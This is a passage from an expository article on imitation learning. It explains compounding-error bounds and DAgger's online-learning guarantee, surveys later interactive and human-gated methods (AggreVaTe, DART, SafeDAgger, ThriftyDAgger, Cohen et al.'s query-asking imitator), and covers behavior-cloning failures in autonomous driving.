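Adding up over $t$ gives $u(\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_T)=uT\varepsilon$, which completes the proof.

The 2010 proof had to assume the worst case after the first mistake, because errors on the expert's states don't measure what the learner does elsewhere. When $\varepsilon$ is measured on the learner's own states, it already includes the later mistakes, and each adds separately to the bound. Forward training benefits directly because it trains each policy on the distribution of states it will meet. DAgger needs a further argument to show that one of its policies has a small $\varepsilon$.

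### When a mistake can be undone

The new bound improves on $T^2\varepsilon$ only if $u$ is well below $T$. The easiest case is the mismatch cost, which is 1 for each action that differs from the expert's. If the expert takes over after a wrong action, it adds no further cost, so $u\le1$ and the bound is $T\varepsilon$.

In the fork example with $T=100$, the cloned policy had an error of 0.001 on the expert's states. On its own states its error is 0.1, because one run in ten consists entirely of mistakes. The new bound is therefore $1\times100\times0.1=10$, which equals both the old bound and the true cost. DAgger can still improve on this policy, because its second round would almost certainly include visits to $s_2$ with the expert's labels, and a policy that learned from them would make at most one mistake per run.

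With other costs, $u$ depends on how quickly the expert can recover from a mistake. Suppose the shadow-shy car incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends well off center, and a driver who takes over after a twitch needs three such steps to straighten out. Then $u$ is about 3, and a policy with an error of 0.001 on its own frames would incur at most 0.3 more cost than the expert over a hundred steps. The quadratic theorem gives a limit of 10. More generally, if the expert's actions shrink the effect of a mistake by a constant factor at every step, the effects form a geometric series, and their sum stays bounded however long the horizon is. If the effect halves at each step, the sum is at most $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$.

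At the other extreme, even an expert can't undo the mistake. Duisterhof and colleagues contrast walking across a flat field with walking along a narrow mountain ridge. The walker may misstep equally often in both places, but on the ridge one misstep can ruin the rest of the run, so $u$ is about $T$ and the guarantee goes back to $T^2\varepsilon$. If a walker slips with probability 0.001 at each step and can never recover from a slip, expert labels for the states after a fall don't reduce the loss. The expected loss over 100 steps is 4.89, the same as for the cloned car that never steered back.

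*Of Moments and Matching* (2021) makes the same point as a theorem. When $u$ is of order $T$, an error rate of $\kappa$ in a single state can reduce total performance by an amount on the order of $\kappa T^2$, even though the expert labels the learner's own states. For this reduction to grow only linearly with $T$, the error rate would have to fall as the task gets longer. DAgger also counts every disagreement equally, so it doesn't concentrate on the dangerous states. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) uses the example of driving near a cliff edge to argue for weighting each error by how much harm it does.

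### A guarantee from online learning

DAgger produces a sequence of policies, each of which changes the states that come up next. To show that one of them does well on its own states, Ross and colleagues borrowed from *online learning*, the study of learners that must commit to a choice before they find out how it will be scored. In round $i$ the learner picks a policy $\pi_i$, then receives a loss function $\ell_i$ and incurs the loss $\ell_i(\pi_i)$. The loss functions can change in any way from round to round, even in response to the learner's choices. The measure of success is the average *regret*, the gap between the learner's average loss and that of the best fixed policy in hindsight:

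$$\gamma_N=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\pi_i)-\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\pi).$$

A *no-regret learner* is one for which $\gamma_N$ approaches zero (or falls below it) as the number of rounds grows.

To apply this to imitation, Ross and colleagues score each round on the current policy's states:

$$\ell_i(\pi)=\mathbb E_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big].$$

Any policy can receive a score on these states, but for $\pi_i$ the score has a special meaning. The number $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ is the loss of $\pi_i$ on its own distribution, the quantity that behavioral cloning cannot measure. Take the simple case in which the learner drives alone. Write $\varepsilon_N$ for the second term in the regret, the average loss of the best fixed policy in hindsight. The smallest of $N$ numbers is never larger than their average, so

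$$\min_{i}\,\ell_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\pi_i)\;=\;\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N .$$

At least one policy in the sequence therefore has a loss of at most $\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$ on the states it visits. If the loss is never smaller than the probability of disagreeing with the expert, then by the previous theorem that policy's cost $J$ exceeds $J(\pi^*)$ by at most $uT(\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N)$.

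It remains to show that DAgger is a no-regret learner. Training on all data so far means choosing the policy that would have done best in the past rounds, which online-learning theorists call *Follow-the-Leader*. This strategy doesn't always work. Suppose the class contains only two policies. One always drifts to the left side of the road and acts wrongly there, but would act correctly on the right side, and the other does the opposite. Whichever policy drives, the new data favor the other, so Follow-the-Leader keeps switching between them and has a loss of 1 in every round. Either policy, held fixed, would have averaged about one half on the same data. The regret therefore never shrinks, and neither policy does well on its own states.

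Ross and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the loss is bounded and *strongly convex*, meaning that as a function of the policy it curves upward like a bowl, with at least a certain curvature everywhere. Such a loss has a single lowest point, and as data accumulate, one more batch can move that point only a little. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) bounds the regret in this case by a constant times $(\ln N+1)/N$. Squared error with a linear policy can meet the condition, but deep neural networks don't. Bagnell wrote in 2015 that formal results existed only for simpler learners, such as linear predictors and kernel machines, although the method seemed to work well for other learners too.

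To keep the regret term $uT\gamma_N$ below a constant, the number of rounds $N$ must be of order $uT$, up to logarithmic factors. For a task with 1,000 decisions, $u=1$ and a constant of 1 in the regret bound, this is about 10,000 rounds. Mixing in the expert adds another term, because the data then come from $\pi_i$ rather than $\hat\pi_i$. This term vanishes as $N$ grows if the average of the $\beta_i$ goes to zero.

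This analysis assumes infinitely many runs per round, so that the learner's loss is known exactly. With finitely many, chance adds an error, which Ross and colleagues bound, for losses up to 1, by $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/(mN)}$, where $m$ is the number of runs per round and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. Getting this below $1/T$ with 95% confidence for $T=1{,}000$ would take six million runs in total. They suggest that a sharper analysis might need only about $T\ln(T/\delta)$ runs, or roughly 10,000 here. DAgger needed far fewer in their experiments, so the theorem gives a reason to expect it to succeed eventually but doesn't explain why it succeeded so quickly.

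### The best policy in hindsight may be a poor one

Running more rounds does not reduce $\varepsilon_N$, the loss of the best fixed policy on all the states that the sequence visited. If the problem is realizable, meaning that the policy class contains the expert, $\varepsilon_N$ is zero. In a misspecified problem, one policy must fit the middle of the road, the verge and every odd position that early policies got into, and perhaps no policy in the class can do this well. As Bagnell states the guarantee, either the supervised learning problem becomes too hard or one of the policies matches the teacher with about $T\varepsilon$ error.

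Nobody can tell in advance which of these will happen, because $\varepsilon_N$ depends on states the policies have not yet visited. *Physical AI* likewise describes the bounds as depending on the loss achievable at visited states. One can assume that the class contains a good policy for every possible mix of states, but this is a strong assumption about a class chosen for convenience.

Cheng and Boots show how badly this training can go with an example in which the policy is a single number $x$. The first action, $x$, moves the state from 0 to $10x$. The second action should equal the new state, but the policy can only output $x$ again, and the loss is the squared difference between the two. Setting $x=0$ gives zero loss. If rounding error makes the first policy $x=1$, however, the state becomes 10 and the expert's label is 10. Each new policy is the average of all the labels so far, so the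 second policy is 10, which leads to state 100 and label 100. The third policy is then 55, the average of 10 and 100, and the fourth is 220.

The loss of a policy in this example is $81x^2$, so it rises from 81 to almost four million in four rounds, even though the class contains a perfect policy. The guarantee still holds but is very weak, because the labels after four rounds are 10, 100, 550 and 2,200, and even the best fixed number for them, 715, misses each by more than 100. Cheng and Boots use a variant of DAgger here that ignores the first action. Plain DAgger with squared error would count that action too and produce 1, 5, 15, 35, which also grows without limit. If the first action is multiplied by a factor below 1 instead of by 10, the sequence converges to zero. Convergence therefore depends on how strongly a change in the policy changes the states it will face.

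The example also shows why the theorem guarantees only that *some* policy in the sequence performs well, in this case the first. Finding the best one requires more test runs for each candidate. In practice people often return the last policy, which Bagnell considers usually sufficient.

### Two games and a handwriting test

The 2011 experiments began with *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game similar to Mario Kart. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere, and the game then puts it back in the middle of the track. A human expert steered with a joystick while the kart moved at a fixed speed. The learner was a linear formula that computed the steering from the colors of a 25-by-19-pixel image five times a second. Each lap gave about 1,000 data points. DAgger and SMILe both trained for 20 rounds of one lap each, and under DAgger only the learner steered the kart after the first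 round.

Extra laps by the expert didn't improve the cloned policy, because they were all nearly the same and contained no recoveries. Bagnell later wrote that it fell three to four times per lap. The SMILe policy still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds, which Ross and colleagues attributed partly to its random choice among policies. DAgger's policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. All three methods used the same kind of learner and the same number of labels, so the difference came from which states were labeled. The game was a favorable setting, though, because its automatic reset makes falls easy to recover from and the policy only had to master one track.

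*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) ran a similar comparison on the robot task of retrieving objects from dense clutter.

| Labels | Success with labels on the teacher's states | Success with labels on states from DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 26,373 | 66.7% | 87.8% |
| 111,555 | 78.8% | 90.7% |

More expert data helped here, unlike in the kart game, but four times as many labels on the teacher's states still gave a worse result than the smaller set that included the student's states. Most of DAgger's gain came in its first round, which raised success from 66.7% to 87.1%. Rounds two and three added about two points each, and the confidence intervals for both gains include zero.

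The second game in 2011 was *Super Mario Bros.*, in which a character runs and jumps through a stage full of gaps and enemies. The expert was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the consequences of every action. The learner used four linear classifiers to decide which buttons to press, based only on 27,152 features of the screen and the recent past. Each of the 20 rounds added 5,000 data points. The score was the average distance covered on randomly generated stages about 4,250 units long.

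The cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings never showed how to get out of that position. Policies trained on their own states got stuck there too, but they received labels for those states and learned to get out. DAgger reached an average distance of 2,980 when the learner acted alone after round one and 3,030 when $\beta_i$ was halved each round, both about 70% of a stage. The learner couldn't see everything the planner used, so perhaps no policy in its class could have matched the planner. The experiment didn't measure how much of the shortfall this explains.

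A slower handover, with $\beta_i=0.9^{i-1}$, did worse, and the policy was still improving when training stopped. The reason may be that practically none of the data came from the learner driving alone. A completed stage has about 150 decisions, and the expert would still have made about 20 of them in round 20. With halving, the expert made less than one decision per stage on average from round nine onward.

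DAgger also beat SMILe and SEARN, an algorithm for labeling sequences that Hal Daumé III, John Langford and Daniel Marcu published in 2009. Ross and colleagues tried ten settings of SEARN's mixing rate, and DAgger did better than all of them.

The handwriting test was a sequence labeling problem, the kind Kääriäinen had analyzed. The dataset had about 6,600 words containing 52,000 letters. A linear classifier labeled the letters of each word from left to right, using the image of the current letter and its own prediction of the previous one. Ross and colleagues trained on nine tenths of the words and tested on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested on every tenth. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of letters right, one trained with the correct previous letter got 83.6%, and one trained with DAgger got 85.5%.

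DAgger thus removed about 12% of the errors that remained, far less than in the kart game. The words average only eight letters, and 128 of the classifier's 154 inputs are pixels of the current image, which stay the same whatever the program guessed before. A wrong guess therefore has a limited effect on later guesses, and there is less compounding to prevent. SEARN's most aggressive setting, which had been unstable in the Mario game, did about as well as DAgger here.

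The choice of expert can also limit the benefit of interaction. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) compared three planning programs as teachers and found that DAgger brought meaningful gains mainly with a full-information expert, which plans with knowledge that the learner lacks. The gains with the other two were marginal, and training time more than doubled for one of them. Theorists have since found worst cases in which asking the expert about the learner's own states gives no advantage over copying recordings.

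## 2013 to 2026: asking the expert less often, and learning without resets

DAgger runs policies before they are fully trained, which caused problems in 2013 when Ross, Bagnell and others trained a drone to fly through cluttered natural surroundings. According to *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016), that project needed a way for a person to override the policy. DAgger can also require many labels. In Zhang and Cho's racing simulator, a single round collected up to 390,000 states. Later methods try to collect examples of recovering from mistakes with less of the expert's time, less danger, or both.

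### Asking what a mistake costs

Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, point out that DAgger can reward a learner for driving straight off a cliff because it weights all errors equally. After the car goes over, the expert would hold the wheel straight, so the learner agrees with it almost all the time.

Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (short for "aggregate values to imitate"), records costs instead of correct actions. In each run, the current policy acts until a randomly chosen step $t$ and then tries some action $a$. The expert finishes the run, and the algorithm records the total cost from step $t$ onward. It then trains the next policy on all the records so far to choose actions with low recorded costs.

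Each record is a sample of $Q_t(s,a)$, the quantity that defines the recovery cost $u$. Suppose a wrong action adds 0.1 to the total cost on an open road and 50 beside a cliff. DAgger assigns a loss of 1 to either mistake, while AggreVaTe penalizes the second 500 times as heavily as the first. If the policy class is too simple to get both places right, AggreVaTe will sacrifice accuracy on the open road for accuracy beside the cliff.

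The guarantee has the same step-by-step proof as DAgger's, but AggreVaTe trains on the costs themselves, so $u$ disappears from the formula. With unlimited data in each round, the best policy in the sequence satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+T\,(\varepsilon_{\text{class}}+\varepsilon_{\text{regret}})$$

plus a term that vanishes as the number of rounds grows. Here $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ is how much more the best fixed policy in the class costs per decision than the best available actions, on the states that came up in training, and $\varepsilon_{\text{regret}}$ is the average regret. Unrecoverable mistakes still hurt, because they make $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ large.

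Cheng and Boots treat DAgger as the special case where the cost is the distance between the learner's action and the expert's. They also compare the learner with the expert instead of with the best action, so $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ can be negative. A learner that receives costs can therefore end up better than the expert.

Each run gives only one record, whereas DAgger gets a label at every step. For a task with 100 decisions, collecting 5,000 records takes 5,000 runs instead of 50. The action tried at step $t$ may also lead over the cliff. The method therefore suits a simulator with a planning program as the expert much better than a real car with a person as the expert.

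Ross and Bagnell describe a case in which the method fails even with perfect cost records. Two roads lead to the goal, a short one along a narrow ridge and a longer, safe one. The costs are recorded with the expert driving after the turn. The expert can drive the ridge, so the recorded cost of turning onto it is low. If no policy in the class can stay on the ridge, the learner may still turn onto it and fall, although it could have driven the long road safely.

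### Adding noise while the expert drives

The training data can also include recoveries without the learner ever taking control. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations. In driving, for example, the noise makes the car swerve a little, the driver steers back, and the training label is the steering the driver intended.

The noise should resemble the mistakes of the finished policy, which nobody knows before training it. DART therefore alternates between recording and training. After each round, it compares the policy's actions with the expert's on demonstrations and sets the noise to match the differences. For continuous actions, the noise is Gaussian with covariance

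$$\hat\Sigma=\text{average of }\big(\hat\pi(s)-\pi^*(s)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s)-\pi^*(s)\big)^{\top},$$

which the engineers can then scale to their guess of the final policy's error. For a fixed menu of actions, the rule is simpler: replace the expert's action with a random wrong one with probability $\varepsilon$, the training error.

For the car that twitches at shadows, this means one false twitch per thousand decisions, or about a hundred recoveries in 1,000 km of driving. The twitches would come at random places rather than at shadows. The driver would correct each one immediately, so the recordings would contain few views from far off center. But a car that has learned to correct a one-degree error shouldn't drift that far.

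Laskey and colleagues prove a bound for losses between 0 and 1. The learner's total loss on its own runs differs from its loss on the noisy demonstrations by at most $T\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two distributions over whole runs. This divergence is infinite if the learner can produce a run that the demonstrations never could, as is usual in behavioral cloning. Gaussian noise makes every action possible and keeps $D$ finite. But the two losses can never differ by more than $T$, so the bound is informative only if $D$ is below 2 for the entire run, and the case for DART rests mainly on its experiments.

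DART matched DAgger on four simulated walking and running bodies. On the hardest, a humanoid with 376 state variables, it needed a third of DAgger's computing time. During data collection on the humanoid, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, whereas DAgger's partly trained policies earned over 80% less than the expert. Noise of a fixed size, not fitted to the learner's errors, did poorly.

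The group also had four people teach a Toyota robot to push food packages aside and reach a mustard bottle. With 40 demonstrations per person and method, cloning succeeded in 49% of trials and DART in 79%. Doubling the noise lowered DART's success rate to 72%, perhaps because it disturbed the people too. The theory assumes that noise doesn't change how the expert behaves. Theoretical work on continuous control took up noise injection again as a remedy in 2025.

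### Who decides when a person takes over

Another way to save the expert's time is to let the learner drive until it needs help. Zhang and Cho's *SafeDAgger* trains a second network, the safety policy, to predict whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the safety policy predicts a larger difference, the expert drives, and only those states receive labels.

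They tested this in a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the expert. After three rounds, the SafeDAgger policy drove all the test laps without fault. DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of training examples, which they picked at random from the states it visited. Even the original cloned policy drove perfectly when the safety policy could hand control to the expert, which drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic.

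*HG-DAgger* (short for "human-gated DAgger") lets the person decide when to take over. The learner drives until the person judges the situation unsafe, takes the wheel, brings the car back and returns control with a button. Labels come only from the stretches when the person is driving, with full control and able to feel the car respond. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times in about a kilometer and the DAgger policy once, and each hit one obstacle. The HG-DAgger policy stayed on the road and hit no obstacles, but the experimenters warn that this is too little driving for a firm conclusion.

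The person has to watch all the time and react quickly, and a mistake they overlook never enters the data. DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply either, because it needs labels for the states in which the learner is driving. Zhang and Cho argue that raising SafeDAgger's threshold far enough turns it back into DAgger, since the learner then always drives. But their selection rule would then label nothing, and they kept the threshold fixed in their experiments.

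Disagreement with the expert is also a poor measure of danger, as Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argue in *ThriftyDAgger*. A robot arm moving through empty space can deviate a lot without harm, but a small deviation can ruin a grasp. Their robot asks for help in either of two situations:

- The state is *novel*, meaning that several copies of the policy, trained on different samples of the data, propose very different actions.
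- The state is *risky*, meaning that a learned estimate gives a low chance of completing the task from there.

The user chooses a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the algorithm sets each threshold so that that share of the states seen so far exceeds it. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed actions are close to the person's own and the estimated risk is below its median.

The group compared the methods on a simulated task of picking up a ring and threading it over a peg. LazyDAgger is a variant of SafeDAgger that hands control back later, so people have to switch less often.

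| Method | Who starts a takeover | Takeovers per training run | Human actions per training run | Successes without help, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | – | – | – | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.9 | 19.8 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 1.5 | 13.2 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.5 | 20.3 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.9 | 43.6 | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted people least often but kept them in control longest. In its successful training runs, the person took 42% of the actions, compared with 17% under HG-DAgger, so some of its lead may come from having more labels. Removing either the novelty test or the risk test lowered its score to 49.

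Reducing interruptions matters most when one person supervises several robots. Ten volunteers each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, they played a memory game between calls for help, and the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session. With HG-DAgger, they watched the robots continuously instead of playing the game, but the robots completed an average of only 5.1 tasks.

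### Robots trained on corrections of their own runs

Several robot systems from 2026 use human corrections in this way. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) tested this approach on folding a box and hanging up a jacket. A policy trained on human demonstrations completed 6.8% of the task on average. One round of corrected runs raised this to 50.7%, and a second to 79.8%. Each round let the robot reach later stages of the task, where people could correct new mistakes. Training only on the stretches a person controlled, as HG-DAgger does, gave 69.8% after two rounds, so keeping the robot's own good stretches in the training data helped. The corrected runs were also the first data from the robot itself, which may account for part of the gain over the policy trained on demonstrations.

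*Recova* (2026) reports that the policy needed less help in later rounds. On the task of drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight runs in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. Across its tasks, the corrections raised mean success from 23.8% to 77.5%.

Neither figure shows what the same amount of ordinary demonstration would have achieved. *DreamVLA* (2026) made that comparison in simulation, with a control program as the expert and 800 runs in each condition. After three DAgger rounds, a humanoid robot succeeded in 54%, 60%, 69% and 18% of trials on four tasks, compared with 0%, 54%, 57% and 0% after cloning only successful expert runs. The benefit was modest on the two tasks where cloning already worked about half the time, and largest on one of the two where it never worked.

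Taking over a robot hand with twenty joints is harder than grabbing a steering wheel. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, found that if the operator's fingers are in a different pose from the robot's, the hand jerks at the switch. The recording then begins with the operator matching the pose, which teaches the robot nothing about recovering. They rewind the robot to a moment before the failure, show the operator both poses and blend the commands over two seconds. With reinforcement learning added for some tasks, the final policies succeeded in all 20 trials on each of five tasks. (Twenty successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.)

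Companies can add robots faster than they can add people to correct them. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) starts 96 robots with HG-DAgger and then stops collecting corrections. When a robot fails, the system searches the fleet's successful runs for similar moments and gives those more weight in training. On a phone-packaging task, this raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%. People still marked each run as a success or failure and put everything back in place for the next attempt.

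### An imitator that never restarts

Every method so far depends on resets. DAgger's theory, for example, assumes that the learner can begin again from the same starting conditions as often as necessary. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives the example of a program that emails a software company's potential clients in place of a sales representative. If the program offends a client, nobody can restart the relationship, and no simulator can anticipate everything clients might want.

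Their imitator learns during a single run without end. Its state is the whole history of actions and observations, so no state ever occurs twice. It begins with a list $\Pi$ of possible experts, or *models*, and gives each a prior weight, a positive number that expresses how plausible the model is before any data. The weights sum to 1. At each step the imitator proceeds as follows:

1. Update the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the real expert chose. A model gains weight if it gave those actions a high probability.
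2. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model in the plausible set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it.
4. These probabilities usually sum to less than 1. With the probability left over, $\theta_t$, ask the expert to choose the action.

Suppose two models are plausible. Model A turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, while model B turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. The imitator turns left by itself with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.1, and asks the expert with the remaining probability of 0.2. It would never ask if the models agreed exactly, and would always ask if one model turned left with probability 1 and the other turned right with probability 1.

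### Shrinking queries and rare events

Let $w^*$ be the prior weight of the model that matches the real expert, and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of possible actions. The theorem on queries limits the sum of the cubed query probabilities over all time:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{3}\Big]\;\le\;S,\qquad S=\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w^*}+12\Big).$$

An infinite sum of cubes can be finite only if $\theta_t$ approaches zero, so the imitator asks less and less often. It may never stop asking, though, since query probabilities of $1/\sqrt t$ satisfy the theorem and give about $2\sqrt T$ queries in $T$ steps. In general, the expected number of queries in $T$ steps is at most $T^{2/3}S^{1/3}$. The cube appears because the proof bounds the squared disagreement between models at steps where the expert acts, and the expert acts only with probability $\theta_t$.

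A second theorem shows that the true model stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w^*$, so $\alpha$ should be far below $w^*$.

As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator is never more likely than the expert to take a given action without asking. Including the times it asks, the action is at most $1+\theta_t$ times as likely as under the expert. In the example, if model A is right, the car turns left with probability $0.7+0.2\times0.7=0.84$, which is 1.2 times the expert's 0.7. These factors multiply over a run, so a given sequence of events is at most $(1+\theta_1)(1+\theta_2)\cdots$ times as likely as under the expert.

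If the queries were always few, this product would stay small and rare events would stay about as rare. But the theorem limits them only on average, and the disaster in question might happen in just those runs in which the imitator asks unusually often. The result is therefore weaker. Take any event that can happen within $T$ steps. Let $p$ be its probability when the expert always acts, and $q$ the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model stays plausible throughout. Then

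$$q\;\le\;\frac{T^2S}{\Big(\log\dfrac{T^2S}{27p}-3\log\log\Big(1+\dfrac{T^{2/3}S^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\Big)\Big)^{3}} .$$

As $p$ goes to zero, so does the limit on $q$, but only about as fast as $1/(\log(1/p))^3$. Combining two lines of the proof gives a version that is easier to use:

$$p\;\ge\;q\,\exp\!\Big(-\big(T^2S/q\big)^{1/3}\Big).$$

The total probability of the event under the imitator is at most $q+\alpha/w^*$. Both theorems about events and actions require a *fair* setting, in which neither the world nor the expert reacts to whether the imitator or the expert chose an action. Clients would break this condition if they wrote differently once they suspected they were dealing with a machine.

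The theorem's limit on $q$ is weak for events that are merely rare. Even in an easy case, with two actions, two models of equal weight, $\alpha=0.05$ and 1,000 steps, $S$ is 960,000, and the limit is below 1 only if $p$ is less than about $10^{-4284}$. The theorem is much more useful for things the expert would never do. If $p=0$, then $q=0$, and the imitator's total risk is at most $\alpha/w^*$ however long it runs. This is because the true model gives the fatal action a probability of zero, so the imitator can't choose it, and the expert won't choose it when asked.

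### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the rule with an agency that recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each recommendation, the expert answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She answers yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the question. Three clients and four questions give twelve probabilities, so there are $3^{12}=531{,}441$ possible experts. A client quits if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the right one, so a single "no" where the client always wants "yes" makes the client quit.

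In 20 runs of 32,768 steps with $\alpha=10^{-14}$, the imitator asked the expert about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Only three steps in eight call for a recommendation, so it asked on about 4% of the steps where it could have needed help. At step 1,000 of one run, the leading model gave one combination of answers a probability of 22%, while other plausible models gave it between 11% and 44%, and the imitator used the lowest value, 11%.

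The theorem did not predict this performance. If all models start with equal weight, $S$ is about $2\times10^{50}$, whereas the cubes of 32,768 probabilities can't add up to more than 32,768. The example is also easier for the imitator because which client needs a restaurant next is random and doesn't depend on earlier recommendations. A mistake can lose a client but can't lead the imitator into unfamiliar situations, so the example tests the rule for asking but hardly tests compounding error.

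### What the guarantee requires

These theorems require the expert to be in the list of models. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often infeasible, since any computational model of a real person will be somewhat wrong. If every model in the list shares the same error, they can all predict the same wrong action, and then the leftover probability is zero and the imitator doesn't ask the expert. DAgger's guarantee includes a term, $\varepsilon_N$, that grows when no policy in the class fits the expert, but these theorems have no such term.

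The list must also be countable, meaning that its members can be numbered. This is a mild condition, because the list of all computer programs is countable. But in a long list, each model's weight is tiny. A natural prior gives a program of $n$ bits a weight of about $2^{-n}$, so an expert who takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about $10^{-301}$. Since $\alpha$ has to be smaller still, $S$ grows at least as fast as $1/w^{*4}$, which is more than $10^{1200}$ here. Setting $\alpha$ also requires an estimate of $w^*$, and the paper offers no general method. If $\alpha$ is too large, the true model may drop out of the plausible set, and if it is too small, the imitator keeps asking the expert for much longer.

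It can help if the learner watches the expert for a while before starting. If, at each step, half of the remaining weight belongs to models that confidently predict the wrong action, the true model's weight nearly doubles, and a thousand steps could bring it from $10^{-301}$ to a substantial share. In the worst case, each step rules out only one model, and the true model's weight hardly changes.

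Computation is also an obstacle. In the travel agency, the update is easy because the weights can be updated separately for each of twelve questions with three answers each. With a list of general programs, the imitator would have to run an enormous number of them on the entire history at every step. Cohen and colleagues show that restricting the list to programs that run in linear time makes the imitator computable, but it is still far from practical.

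HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger measure disagreement among a handful of networks, which is similar to this rule but takes less computation. Disagreement among the networks, like disagreement among Cohen and colleagues' models, is a sign that the data don't yet determine what the expert would do. But the networks may all differ from the expert, so the theorems don't apply.

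## 2018 to 2021: when copying fails in driving and in benchmarks

Between 2018 and 2021, two sets of results seemed to contradict each other. Cloned driving policies predicted a driver's actions well on held-out recordings but failed when they drove. Yet on standard simulated control benchmarks, such as balancing a pole or making a two-legged body walk, cloned policies did almost as well as the expert. Researchers also began to disagree about whether the driving failures came from compounding error or from a confusion of cause and effect.

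### Good predictions, bad driving

For *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving network at the self-driving company Waymo on about 60 days of continuous human driving. The network received an overhead drawing of the road, the route, the traffic lights and the other vehicles, so it didn't have to interpret camera images. In simulation, the cloned version followed lanes and stopped at signs and red lights. But when the team started it off center and pointing the wrong way on the approach to a bend, it recovered in none of 20 trials.

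Adding artificially displaced paths to the training data, much as Pomerleau had done, let the network recover in half of the trials. Two further versions were also trained with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, and with less weight on imitation. Both recovered in all 20 trials, and one became the final network, which later drove a real car. On 10,000 recorded examples, however, the cloned network predicted the human driver's path more accurately than the final one did, so choosing between them by held-out error would have selected the worse driver.

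*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) tested cloning in traffic in the CARLA simulator. The expert was a program that knew the position of every car and pedestrian. The best network, trained on ten hours of the expert's driving, completed 97% of trips on empty streets, 83% in regular traffic and 42% in dense traffic. In a new town with new weather, the figures were 90%, 56% and 24%.

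Ten times as much data sometimes made the driving worse. The table gives results on empty streets, where a timeout means the car didn't reach its goal in time.

| Test condition | Success, 10 hours of data | Success, 100 hours | Timeouts, 10 hours | Timeouts, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| New weather | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| New town | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |
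| New town and new weather | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |

Only the last row shows a large loss, and the extra data helped in the new town with familiar weather. Networks that differed only in their random seed behaved quite differently, so a single comparison is weak evidence. But when Codevilla and colleagues trained networks four times on each amount of data, the average share of trips that ended with a stalled car also rose with the amount of data.

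### The braking loop

Codevilla and colleagues call the stalling the *inertia problem*. Their network received the car's speed as an input, and in the recordings a stopped car almost always stays stopped at the next moment.

Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds while a camera records ten frames a second. The driver keeps the car still in 299 of the 300 frames and pulls away in the last one. The rule "if the car is standing, keep it standing" matches the driver's action in all but one frame, a training error of 0.33%. A car that follows this rule stops at its first red light and never leaves. Recording more hours of driving mostly adds more frames of waiting.

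The same loop can start on an open road if the policy's inputs reveal its last action. If the policy brakes once by mistake, its next input shows that it just braked. In the recordings, "brake" usually follows "brake", so the policy brakes again. Kääriäinen's sequence labeler failed in the same way because it tended to repeat its previous answer.

The loop can also prevent braking. Bansal and colleagues warn that a network given the car's past positions may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down, as it always is in recordings of human drivers. When a network that has learned this drives, the car doesn't start slowing down, so it runs the sign. To discourage this, they hid the past positions in half of the training examples. Their cloned network was trained this way and still failed all 20 recovery trials, so copying past motion can't be the whole explanation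 for its failures.

### Causal misidentification

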